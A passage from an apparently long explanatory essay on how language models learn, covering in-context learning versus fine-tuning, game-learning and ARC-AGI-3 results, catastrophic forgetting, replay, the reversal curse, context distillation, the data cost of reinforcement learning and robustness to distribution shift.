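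They also compared how the three best students and agents using Opus 5 behaved on the games that stay the same from play to play. Students repeated less of their previous play, with an average similarity of 0.54 between consecutive action sequences, against 0.66 for the agents. After a play that went worse than the one before, students set a new personal best on the next play in 13 of 39 cases, and agents in 52 of 238. The sample of students is small, and the researchers chose them for their high peak scores, which makes new personal bests more likely in their records.

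In ten of the games, the layout, characters or objects change between plays while the rule stays the same. When these surface features changed, Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51 points per play, while the slope of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, fell from 4.90 to 2.23. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, one GPT-5 Mini agent kept serving whichever dish was first on the menu, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compared the accepted dishes, ruled out sourness and temperature, and then tested saltiness.

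### Why raw records often beat summaries

Li and colleagues also compared five ways of carrying experience from one play to the next. One pastes the full record of earlier plays into the context. Others ask a model to write lessons, reusable workflows or revised instructions. With Kimi K3, the raw record had the highest peak, gain and slope, and tied for the highest mean. With Opus 5, written lessons and revised instructions gave higher peaks than the raw record. Averaged over three models, the raw record had the highest mean, gain and slope, but written lessons had the highest peak, at 60.0 compared with 57.6 for the raw record.

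A summary can turn a weak conclusion into a firm rule. In the gem game, one Opus 5 agent tried a single fusion of two advanced gems, jade and opal, and got worthless slag. The next instructions were to never fuse advanced gems, which ruled out combinations the agent had not tested. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three plays. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the instruction worked like a prior of zero, because the agent would never gather the evidence that could correct it. A model that has the raw record can see that the rule came from one attempt and revise it.

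This is one case, and Li and colleagues don't claim that summarizing explains the difference in averages. A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a complete record. In another trial, an Opus 5 agent in OpenCode decided after a failed fusion that it had found every useful recipe, and kept repeating the same plan.

### Learning curves in other games

A player's decisions can change without a clear change in the final score. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each move with the obvious greedy one. In Othello, the greedy move is the one that flips the most discs, which often leaves the player with few good moves later. In a game about trapping a cat, the greedy move is to block the cell nearest the cat. Over repeated games, people fairly steadily made fewer greedy moves and more moves that a search program rated highly. Agents designed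 to learn from experience improved unevenly, and their gains often didn't last.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, found a similar contrast in groups. Between two and 17 players each choose a number, without communicating, and try to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. Human groups needed on average 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when told only the direction, and 0.57 fewer when also told the size of the error. For most groups of models the number of rounds barely changed, and one group, running Gemini 2.0 Flash, needed 0.89 more rounds with each game.

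Many of the people learned to keep their own number fixed and let others adjust, while the models went on changing theirs in almost every round. But the models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the researchers kept only the numbers in the context for later rounds, to save space. This may have reduced how much the models learned, given how badly Botos and colleagues' models did without their reasoning.

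In other games, models learn from context better than people do. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), models played 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, each with a pattern that an attentive opponent can exploit. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had played the same programs. The researchers then searched for short programs that would reproduce each player's choices. The program that best fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the one that best fitted people. All the researchers worked for Google, which makes Gemini, but the task suits any language model because every past round stays word for word in its context, while a person has to remember the moves.

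### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize foundation's latest test focuses on the speed of learning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an environment on first contact. Each environment is a small game on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, which object it controls and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

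The baseline for each level is the number of actions a fairly typical person took, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes as an upper median. An agent that uses more actions gets credit equal to the square of the baseline divided by its own count. With a baseline of 100 actions, an agent that needs 125 gets 64% of the credit, (100/125)², and one that needs 200 gets 25%. Later levels count for more within a game, and the final score is the average over games (*Schema*, 2026). There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones on which the organizers run models, and 55 private ones for a competition. An agent beats the benchmark if it matches people's efficiency on average across the private games, seeing each for the first time.

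The scoring penalizes blind trial and error, but it counts only actions, so a model may think for any length of time between moves. Action efficiency therefore measures how much a player learns from each outside example, regardless of how much computation it uses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. The Standard run cost $26,000, and the adapter run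 cost $19,000, or about $345 for each of the 55 games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense its context. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

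TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's published 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the jump to Astra's 99.9% partly reflects a change of harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

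Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model had in its context and how the harness managed it. As with the gem game, a model that keeps only its own notes loses evidence that it may need later. But the adapter also condenses the record, so compression isn't always harmful. It may matter more that the model keeps its reasoning along with its observations.

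These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that models adapt slowly in unfamiliar settings. On a test designed to limit the use of stored knowledge, a model with frozen weights learned new games in fewer actions than a typical person. The games may not have been entirely unfamiliar, because OpenAI knew the format and could study the 25 public games, although the 55 in the test were different. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place on a general index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so Astra's 62.7% may not be the best that current models can do in the Standard harness.

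### Going over the context again

Lee and colleagues developed a method they call sleep, which makes a model process its context more thoroughly, whereas a harness changes what that context contains. After every 256 tokens, the model stops and runs the finished block through its layers again, once or several times, then uses the results to revise the keys and values it stored for that block. A small learned gate controls how much of each old entry to keep, so that later passes don't overwrite details the model may still need. The model then continues at its normal speed. The extra passes make the computation deeper but barely enlarge the network, because they reuse the same layers and the gates add less than 2% to the weights.

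During training, the model's predictions within a block come only from the first pass. The later passes reduce the error only if they make the stored block more useful for predicting the text that follows, so training optimizes them for that purpose.

Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights on up to about 100 billion tokens. They tested adaptation on code from 13 software projects that began in 2025, after the training text was collected. An ordinary model read 16,000 tokens of a project and then predicted the next 256. A model that read everything twice reached the same error with about 7,600 tokens of context (a 2.10-fold reduction). With four passes, it needed about 6,700 (a 2.39-fold reduction).

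The curves also support the view that depth is at least part of why larger models learn faster from context. In the first block, before any sleep, the sleeping models predicted slightly worse than the ordinary one, so their prior was no better. Their advantage appeared immediately after each sleep and grew as the context got longer. Extra depth therefore made the curve steeper without a better prior, though this doesn't rule out that better priors also help larger models.

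On smaller tests with worked examples, such as sorting reviews into "foo" and "bar" or inferring a rule for rearranging words, the ordinary model often levelled off while the sleeping models kept improving. Four passes were not always better than two.

Training takes about twice as much computation with two passes and four times as much with four, and the wait for a model's first word grows by about the same factors. The delay after that is small. With 128,000 tokens already in the context, generating text took 2.6% longer with two passes and 7.6% longer with four. Lee and colleagues gave all the models equal amounts of training text but not equal computation. A developer could use the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model, which would also learn faster from context, though it would be slower to run. They haven't tested the method on large models or after fine-tuning and reinforcement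 learning, where the benefit could be bigger or smaller.

### What the context cannot hold

A twofold improvement makes better use of the context but does not remove its limits. The cache grows with every token, and each new token must be compared with all the stored keys, so longer contexts take more memory and computation. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 43,000 tokens in a waking day, so the 128,000 tokens in Lee and colleagues' timing test would hold about three days. When Li and colleagues' raw records grew too long for the context, their software dropped the oldest plays first.

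The other limit, which applies even to short lessons, is that what the models learned about a game was only in the text. Li and colleagues ran a version of each agent that kept its record during a play but lost it before the next. Kimi K3 then gained 0.3 points between its first and last plays, and Opus 5 lost 5.1. With the raw record restored, they gained 16.9 and 11.4 points, respectively.

Someone can save that text and paste it back, which is how most agents now appear to remember. But each saved lesson leaves less room for the task and the other lessons.

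## Durable learning through weight updates

What a model learns through weight updates takes up no room in its context and remains after the session ends. But every training step also changes weights that the network uses for other knowledge and skills, so learning something new can damage what it learned earlier.

### What one training step changes

When developers fine-tune a model on a new fact, each step moves the weights against the gradient, a list that tells for each weight how fast the error on that fact would rise if the weight increased:

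new weights = old weights − η × g_new

Here g_new is the gradient for the new fact and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The error on the new fact falls. What happens to an old fact depends on its own gradient, g_old, because for a small step

change in error on the old fact ≈ −η × (g_new · g_old)

The dot stands for the same product of two lists as in attention. If the result is positive, learning the new fact also improves the network's recall of the old one, and if it is negative, that recall gets worse. A fact the network knows perfectly has a gradient of zero, so the first tiny step hardly harms it. The harm builds up over later steps, once the weights have moved.

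Training a network on one question can make it lose the right answer to another, even if the network has only two weights, u and v. It answers a question with features x and y by computing ux + vy. Question A has features 1 and 1, and its right answer is 1. Question B has features 1 and 0, and its right answer is 0. The network starts with u = 1 and v = 0, so it answers A correctly but gives 1 for B. We then train it on B alone, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. Each step halves u and leaves v at 0, so the answers to both questions halve too. After ten steps both are about 0.001, which is nearly right for B but wrong for A.

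The network could have stored both facts, since u = 0 and v = 1 would answer both questions correctly. But training on B never changes v, because B doesn't use the second feature, and B's gradient doesn't reflect the new error on A. Researchers call this loss of A catastrophic forgetting. A large network can have the same problem because it spreads each fact over many weights and uses each weight for many facts.

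The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. If we follow every step on B with a step on A, then after ten rounds u is 0.06 and v is 0.94, so the network outputs exactly 1 for A and 0.06 for B. It has kept the old fact, but it learned the new one more slowly than it did when trained on B alone, and we needed access to the old data.

### Replay can also help the new skill

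In the example, protecting the old skill hinders learning the new one. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help language models learn the new skill faster. They trained 150-million-parameter models for 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million of the available tokens came from the target domain, which was mathematics, computer code or following instructions. The rest was ordinary web text. In some runs they mixed fresh web text into the fine-tuning stage and shortened pre-training by the same number of steps.

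A gain of 1.5 means that the comparison method would need 1.5 times as much text from the new domain to reach the same error.

| New domain | Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | One continuous run instead of separate fine-tuning | Replay within the continuous run | Best mixture throughout the continuous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 6.37 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 9.92 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
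| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.77 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The first two columns compare with ordinary fine-tuning, and the last two compare with the continuous run. (One caption in the paper labels the 1.87 and 2.06 as results for mathematics, but the text gives them for instructions.) In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate falls almost to zero at the end of pre-training and then restarts at a higher value. In the continuous run, it stays high until the last tenth of training, so the model sees the new data while its weights can still change easily. Multiplying the second and fourth columns gives a total gain of 13 to 16 times. Fine-tuning a finished model may therefore use data from the new domain very inefficiently, but most of the gain requires changing pre-training, which a developer adapting a finished model can't do.

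Kotha and Liang suggest that fine-tuning on a small sample makes a model fit the sample's noise, and that mixing in ordinary text, called replay, counteracts this. Replay helped most when pre-training had contained little of the new domain. When pre-training had already included three quarters of the code, more replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

Their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, showed smaller gains. Accuracy on a web-navigation test was 32.9% without replay, and replay raised it by up to 4.5%. After the model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, the gain on questions in that language was up to 2%. They had to use substitutes for the original pre-training text because Meta hasn't released it. In all these experiments they measured only the new skill, so the figures don't show how much of the old ones survived.

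### The same facts in the weights and in the context

A network can also store a fact in a form that it can use in only one direction. A training step on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" makes each token more likely after the tokens before it, so the description becomes more likely after the name, but nothing in the step makes the name more likely after the description. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al.) showed that a model trained on that sentence, when asked who the first woman in space was, gives the right name no higher a probability than a random one. If the sentence is in the context, the model can answer the reversed question, because attention can match the description in the question to the one in the sentence and pick up the name beside it.

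Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context or through fine-tuning. The first test used 3,600 training examples about invented celebrities. For one group of celebrities the name always came before the description, and for a second group the examples included both orders. The model then had to choose, from four names, the celebrity in the first group who matched a description. It scored near 100% with the whole training set in its context and near zero after fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored 25%, but the fine-tuned model always preferred the names it had seen at the end of a sentence, whatever the description.

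The gap was smaller on other material. On a hundred invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the context still gave better results than fine-tuning. The researchers also wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of real ones. Fine-tuning alone on these articles produced some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that other sentences helped, since a model that has read that eagles have wings has another way to infer that eagles are birds. When the articles mentioned only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else, even having them in context barely helped.

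In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and models the same ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by supposed chess skill. Learners marked statements as true or false, but saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order. The test then covered every pair in both orders, so learners had to reverse statements and link them into chains.

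People took on average ten repetitions of the eight statements to pass 90% on the studied material. Fine-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters took 35, or 3.5 times as many. That ratio depends on the learning rate and other settings, but it is much smaller than the ratios of lifetime data. When the same models learned in context, they took at most two repetitions.

People and the fine-tuned models differed more on the test. When the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, people got 90% right and the models 79%. When it put Presley above Einstein, people got 86% and the models 73%. The models answered every studied statement correctly but did no better than guessing when the statements were reversed. Their scores were higher when they learned in context, but still below people's.

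Of the 54 participants whose results counted, 29 reported keeping an explicit ranking in mind while studying. People who relied on a ranking scored about ten points higher than those who remembered the statements separately, and they answered faster. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking into the context of Llama 3.1 70B, the model answered almost perfectly, so it could use a ranking even though it hadn't produced one from the lesson.

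The comparison slightly favors people because Han and McClelland excluded the 18 of 72 participants who failed to learn the statements well enough. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. A current reasoning model might well write out the ranking before answering, which would help when the statements are in its context but wouldn't change what fine-tuning stores.

### Where fine-tuning wins

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion using artificial languages. Each language has a grammar that generates strings of symbols through nested rules, much as a sentence contains phrases and phrases contain words. The researchers gave 18 open models, with half a billion to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 strings and no instructions. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical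 strings than to strings with a single mistake. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random grammatical string above a random faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, typically about 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the context, which all the models could hold, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning scored higher than in-context learning in most models and about the same in a few.

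The researchers then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the altered languages without further teaching. Fine-tuning lost its advantage and did about as well as the other way of learning. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

The two studies disagree largely because they test different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues' models had to combine a few facts into a conclusion that no training sentence contained. This is easier in context, where the model has all the facts in front of it when it gets the question, than after fine-tuning, which stores each fact separately. Ghosh and colleagues' models had to learn the regularities of hundreds of strings and recognize new strings that shared them, and many small weight updates suit that well. The freight company would therefore do better to put six orders in a new notation in the context,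 and to use weight updates to teach the model the habits of ten thousand old ones.

"Out of distribution" also has two meanings here. It can describe a reversed fact, which follows from the original, so a learner can be expected to get it right. It can also describe a changed grammar rule, which no learner could predict from the old strings. A tie on a test of the changed rule mostly shows how similar the new language is to the old one.

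The format of the data matters too. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting documents into separate sentences made fine-tuning much better on some material but hurt plain fine-tuning on the nonsense articles. In Ghosh and colleagues' languages, in-context learning did worst with symbols that were rare in pre-training, even though the grammar was the same. Repeating the examples also made it worse, whereas fine-tuning normally goes over its data several times. Ghosh and colleagues argue that some earlier studies favoured in-context learning because they stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes. Their own result also depends on the dataset. On a standard set of English sentence pairs, fine-tuning did better outside the distribution too, which they attribute to test material in the pre-training data and a blurred line between familiar and unfamiliar cases.

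### Why success in context weakens lasting learning

The experiments so far kept in-context learning and weight updates apart, but a network that trains on material with helpful context uses both at once. The training signal that raises the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If p is 0.2, the signal is 0.8. If the context has raised p to 0.99, the signal is 0.01, and the weights hardly change. A model that reads the freight code's key before each practice order would therefore get the orders right but store little of the code in its weights.

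Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compared learning through weight updates with in-context learning in small transformers. In one task, each coloured animal belongs at a point on a five-by-five grid, where its colour sets one coordinate and its species the other. The network sees nine of the 25 combinations and has to place the other sixteen. A network that learned only by changing its weights mastered the nine but failed on the sixteen. After practice on 12,000 other tasks of this kind, a network with frozen weights could place new combinations almost perfectly from the nine examples in its context.

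The researchers then let such a network learn in both ways and randomly blocked its attention to the examples. More blocking led to more mistakes and slower learning, but the mistakes produced larger weight changes, so the network remembered more once the examples were gone. People show a similar pattern in the studies that Russin and colleagues cite. They learn a few items almost perfectly after a few presentations, but when they have more items to keep in mind, they learn more slowly and remember better later. Brain recordings also show weaker error signals when people have fewer items to keep in mind, and the weaker signals go with poorer memory.

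Russin and colleagues tested retention by removing the examples, with no delay or other training before the test. They tested the large language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 only on in-context learning. Given the formula, large models probably behave the same way, but the experiment doesn't measure to what extent.

How often examples repeat also affects which kind of learning a learner relies on. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) showed people a ring of alternating pictures and digits, with one of the pictures repeated in the middle. The right answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Each picture always had the same answer, so participants could either find the rule or memorize the digit for each picture. The researchers tested the rule with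 new pictures and memory with familiar pictures whose match was missing from the ring.

| Training | People, new pictures | People, memory |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| A few pictures dominate | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Simple transformers with two attention layers performed much like people, scoring close to 100% on one test and close to chance (10%) on the other. With a mix of both kinds of training, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both the rule and the pictures.

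People and networks behaved differently when they saw one kind of material and then the other. Transformers that first saw varied pictures learned the rule, then lost it while they memorized the repeated ones. In the opposite order, they lost the memorized pictures. People who started with varied pictures did better on the rule than people who started with repeated ones, and remembered the repeated pictures just as well. People could add a second strategy without losing the first. These networks were far smaller than a language model, so the result shows what plain training does by default, but not how badly a large model would forget.

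Such interference also affects people. In a category-learning study that Russin and colleagues model, participants learned categories that had no simple rule somewhat better when examples of the categories alternated than when each category came in its own block. A plain network trained in blocks forgot the first category while it learned the second. The researchers think a weaker form of the same forgetting may explain the human result.

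### The hippocampus and the cortex

People may forget less because the brain has two stores for lasting memories. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, records single experiences quickly, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus keeps the records of similar events apart, so that one doesn't overwrite another. It reactivates these records during rest and sleep, so the cortex can learn from new experiences gradually, mixed in with old ones. This mixing corresponds to alternating B with A in the two-weight network.

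The clearest human evidence comes from patients with amnesia. In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Molaison could still hold a conversation, repeat a short list of digits, and keep a number in mind for minutes if he rehearsed it. Once something distracted him, he forgot both the number and that he had been given one. He kept most of what he had learned long before the operation, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts and events.

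A language model with fixed weights is in a similar position. It has a large store of old knowledge and a good working memory in its context, but it loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. Saved notes help it in roughly the way a notebook helps such a patient. But Molaison improved from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Some of his brain's slow learning therefore still worked, whereas practice has no effect on a model's fixed weights.

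The context isn't a substitute for the hippocampus, which keeps memories after attention has moved on. Han and McClelland suggest modelling human learning as a transformer that reasons over its context and retrieves and revises past experiences in a separate memory store. An agent with a searchable file is a crude version of this model, but it lacks the process by which the fast-learning hippocampus gradually trains the slower-learning neocortex in humans.

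### Moving a lesson from the context into the weights

Developers can imitate that second half by training a model on its own use of a text. In context distillation, one copy of the model answers questions with the text in its context. A second copy answers the same questions without it, and training adjusts the second copy's weights until its answers match. For each token, the error is

Σ p_with × log(p_with / p_without)

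where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, p_with is the probability from the copy that has the text, and p_without is the probability from the copy that doesn't. This avoids the problem that Russin and colleagues describe. The copy that learns can't lean on the text, so the error stays large until its weights contain the lesson.

In a related method, Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and to write out what follows from each document together with all the others. They then added this output to the fine-tuning data. With the added data, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as a model with the whole training set in its context, and it often did better on the nonsense articles. The method had the model turn the statements into a form that could be used to answer more questions before training, as Han and McClelland's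 successful participants did while studying.

Distillation takes more computation than plain fine-tuning, and it could store mistakes as well as insights. In the gem game, one agent inferred from a single failed fusion that advanced gems never combine. Distillation would write that rule into the weights, where nobody could delete it as easily as a line in a file.

Lampinen and colleagues did not train their models on anything else between the lesson and the test. Their scores therefore show that the models had stored the lesson in their weights, but not how long they would retain it. Measuring retention as described earlier would require training the models on other work and testing them again. The two-weight example and the Oxford transformers both suggest that the models could forget much of the lesson unless the later training included some replay.

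Weight updates may add little when the notes stay in the context. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came from saved records, and adding reinforcement learning helped only a little more. We would expect this if success in context leaves few errors to learn from, but the small number of tasks could also explain it.

### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning is the most laborious way to change weights. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that with GRPO, a common version, a model produces hundreds to thousands of rollouts for a single task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

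Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same problem. It makes the steps in attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so the model learns nothing from about 85% of such groups.

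A pass-or-fail score also provides little information. At a success rate of 1%, each score provides 0.08 bits on average, so a thousand attempts yield about 80 bits, and the scores don't identify which of the thousands of steps in each attempt mattered. A 500-token worked solution with an average surprisal of only one bit per token under the model provides 500 bits and ties each one to a particular step. This helps explain why, as Patel notes, developers first need so many demonstrations by human experts. The demonstrations also make early successes more likely.

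The number of rollouts doesn't measure the amount of data, though, because a thousand attempts at one problem are one outside example and a lot of practice. Byrnes and the LessWrong writer disagreed about this distinction in the case of AlphaZero. Patel's stronger argument is that each further skill takes too many outside examples. Even if we excuse the trillions of pre-training tokens as the model's way of catching up with evolution, the next skill should take about as few examples as an educated person needs, but it takes the work of hundreds of experts. Open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months, by one recent estimate, and Patel infers from this that data drives most progress, because a rival can copy data, but not training tricks, through a model's public interface.

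The lag supports the claim that data matters, but it doesn't show that a model needs this much of it. Developers may buy thousands of examples because they want a skill to work reliably for millions of customers and because examples are cheap compared with the revenue. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) measured the need directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 30 specialized tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using 50 to 5,000 examples per task. Some tasks needed only a few dozen examples to reach human level. Others hardly improved until the model had seen many more, and most levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000.

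The model's performance before fine-tuning didn't predict how many examples it would need. A better predictor was how closely the gradients of different examples aligned, measured on 32 examples that the model was unsure about. When gradients conflict, training on each example partly undoes what the model learned from the others, just as B undid A. The tasks were mostly classification and question answering, which are much narrower than writing a merger report, so Patel could fairly reply that they aren't the skills he means.

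The most striking evidence against Patel's argument comes from reinforcement learning. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on some 1,200 problems. They had searched for a problem that worked well, and the model had already read a great deal of mathematics in pre-training. The training probably made it use what it knew more reliably and taught it little new mathematics. One example can therefore be enough for skills that pre-training has largely supplied, which limits Patel's argument, but the result doesn't extend to skills that the pre-training text hardly covers.

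Han and McClelland's result suggests why fine-tuned models need more examples than people do. Their models learned a set of statements in a few times as many repetitions as people needed, but then couldn't reverse them. A developer who wants the model to learn the reversed statements, the rephrasings and the combinations has to supply them as further data, whereas a person would have worked them out alone. Lampinen and colleagues' method shows that a model can write many of those examples itself when prompted, so part of what developers now buy from experts may be inferences that the model could already draw from information in its context.

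## Robustness: whether a skill holds in unfamiliar conditions

A skill that lasts can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix may remember everything a year later but still slide off the road the first time they drive in snow.

### Snow, a new country, a new combination and a fraudster

Snow hides the lane markings from a driver, but the right place for the car is the same as before. If x is a situation and y the right response, snow changes p(x), the frequency of each situation, but not p(y|x), the right response to each one. Researchers call this *covariate shift*.

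When a driver moves from Arizona to Britain, an empty two-lane road looks much the same, but the driver now has to keep left. The correct action for a similar input has changed, so p(y|x) is different, which researchers call *concept shift*. The driver couldn't have learned the new rule from practice in Arizona. They have to notice it or be told, then stop driving on the right while keeping their other driving habits.

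A driver can also meet *a new combination of known parts*. She may have driven through roundabouts and obeyed police officers who waved her through red lights, but never seen an officer directing traffic in a roundabout. Twenty such circumstances, each present or absent, make over a million combinations, so no driver can practise them all.

In the last case, *an opponent* picks the conditions. For example, an insurance fraudster looks for a driver who follows too closely, pulls in front and brakes. A driver who mishandles one situation in 100,000 has an error rate of 0.001% on ordinary roads, but 100% against someone who knows which situation it is and can bring it about.

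Whether a change counts as a new rule also depends on what the learner has learned. For a freight clerk who has memorized that `~` means days late, an order in which it means days early follows a new rule, but a clerk who has learned to work out each company's code from a few solved orders can work out this one the same way. A model that learns from its context could also handle such changes if its training taught it to infer rules and not only to recall them.

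### How varied the training has to be

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on hidden rules, each made of ten numbers. Each example gives ten random inputs and an output, the sum of the inputs after each is multiplied by its hidden number. The model sees up to 50 examples of one rule and predicts the last output.

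A rule's ten numbers can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, and similar rules have arrows that point in similar directions. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on rules whose arrows were within a certain angle of a reference arrow, then tested it on rules at every angle, up to the opposite direction.

Narrow training can let a model learn a rule from fewer examples but cause errors in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a rule multiplies two inputs by hidden numbers a and b and adds the results, with a² + b² = 1. If the inputs 1 and 0 give 0.6, then a is 0.6 and b is either 0.8 or −0.8. A model trained only on rules with a positive b can choose 0.8 after this one example, while a model trained on both kinds needs a second. But if b is really −0.8, the first model will answer 0.8 for the inputs 0 and 1 instead of −0.8.

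The trained models behaved in much this way. The narrowly trained ones learned fastest. With few examples in the context, they beat least squares, the textbook method of fitting such a rule, which needs ten examples to find ten numbers. But they failed on directions outside the slice they had trained on. Once the training angle reached about 120° out of a possible 180°, the models did equally well in every direction, including those they had never trained on, but learned only about as fast as least squares.

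In ten dimensions, a 120° slice contains about 94% of all possible arrows, so the models that generalized only had to fill in the remaining 6%. In three dimensions it contains 75%, and the threshold was still about 120°, which suggests that the threshold depends on the angle rather than the share of arrows covered. Models trained within 45°, less than 1% of the arrows in ten dimensions, did better on the far side than an ideal Bayesian learner with the same training could. That learner gives arrows outside the slice a prior of zero, so it always settles on the nearest arrow inside, and the transformers did better only because they approximated it imperfectly.

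Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 different rules, drawn from slices of twelve different widths. Models that saw too few rules memorized them, even when the slice was wide. Models that saw many similar rules could learn new ones of the same sort, but only those that saw many rules from a wide slice could learn rules from anywhere. Extra layers did not reduce the width needed, which rose to about 135° when the researchers added noise to the outputs or asked for a yes-or-no answer.

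All these test rules had the same form as the training rules, so the experiment covers only a mild shift. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work by Yadlowsky and others in which the relation between examples and answer changed between training and test. Transformers mostly failed in that setting, even after varied training.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask how often unusual tasks should occur in training. They split a model's error on a new task into two parts. One comes from misidentifying the task from the context. The other, which they call generalization error, comes from training on a limited sample of tasks.

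Unusual tasks are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. About one task in 1.7 million lies more than five units from the centre of a normal distribution, compared with one in 65 for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. A model trained on a heavy-tailed mixture of tasks gives unusual ones a higher prior probability, so it needs less evidence to recognize them. But a small sample from that mixture contains a few extreme tasks that can distort what the model learns. Azizian and Hasan prove bounds on generalization error that get worse as the tails get heavier, and report that transformers trained on simulated random processes behaved as the theory predicts.

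The drawback is greatest for models that saw few tasks in training. Azizian and Hasan's upper bound on generalization error loosens as each sequence of examples gets longer, at least for a transformer that reads the whole sequence, and tightens as the number of training tasks grows. Where the tails are light enough, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. If this carries over to language models, it gives one reason why they need so much text. A long tail of rare subjects would prepare a model for unusual requests only if the corpus were big enough to cover the tail. Azizian and Hasan are also more cautious than Goddard and colleagues about how far such learning reaches, and cite their study among several that found models extrapolate to new kinds of task only to a limited extent.

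### Why driving takes machines so much practice

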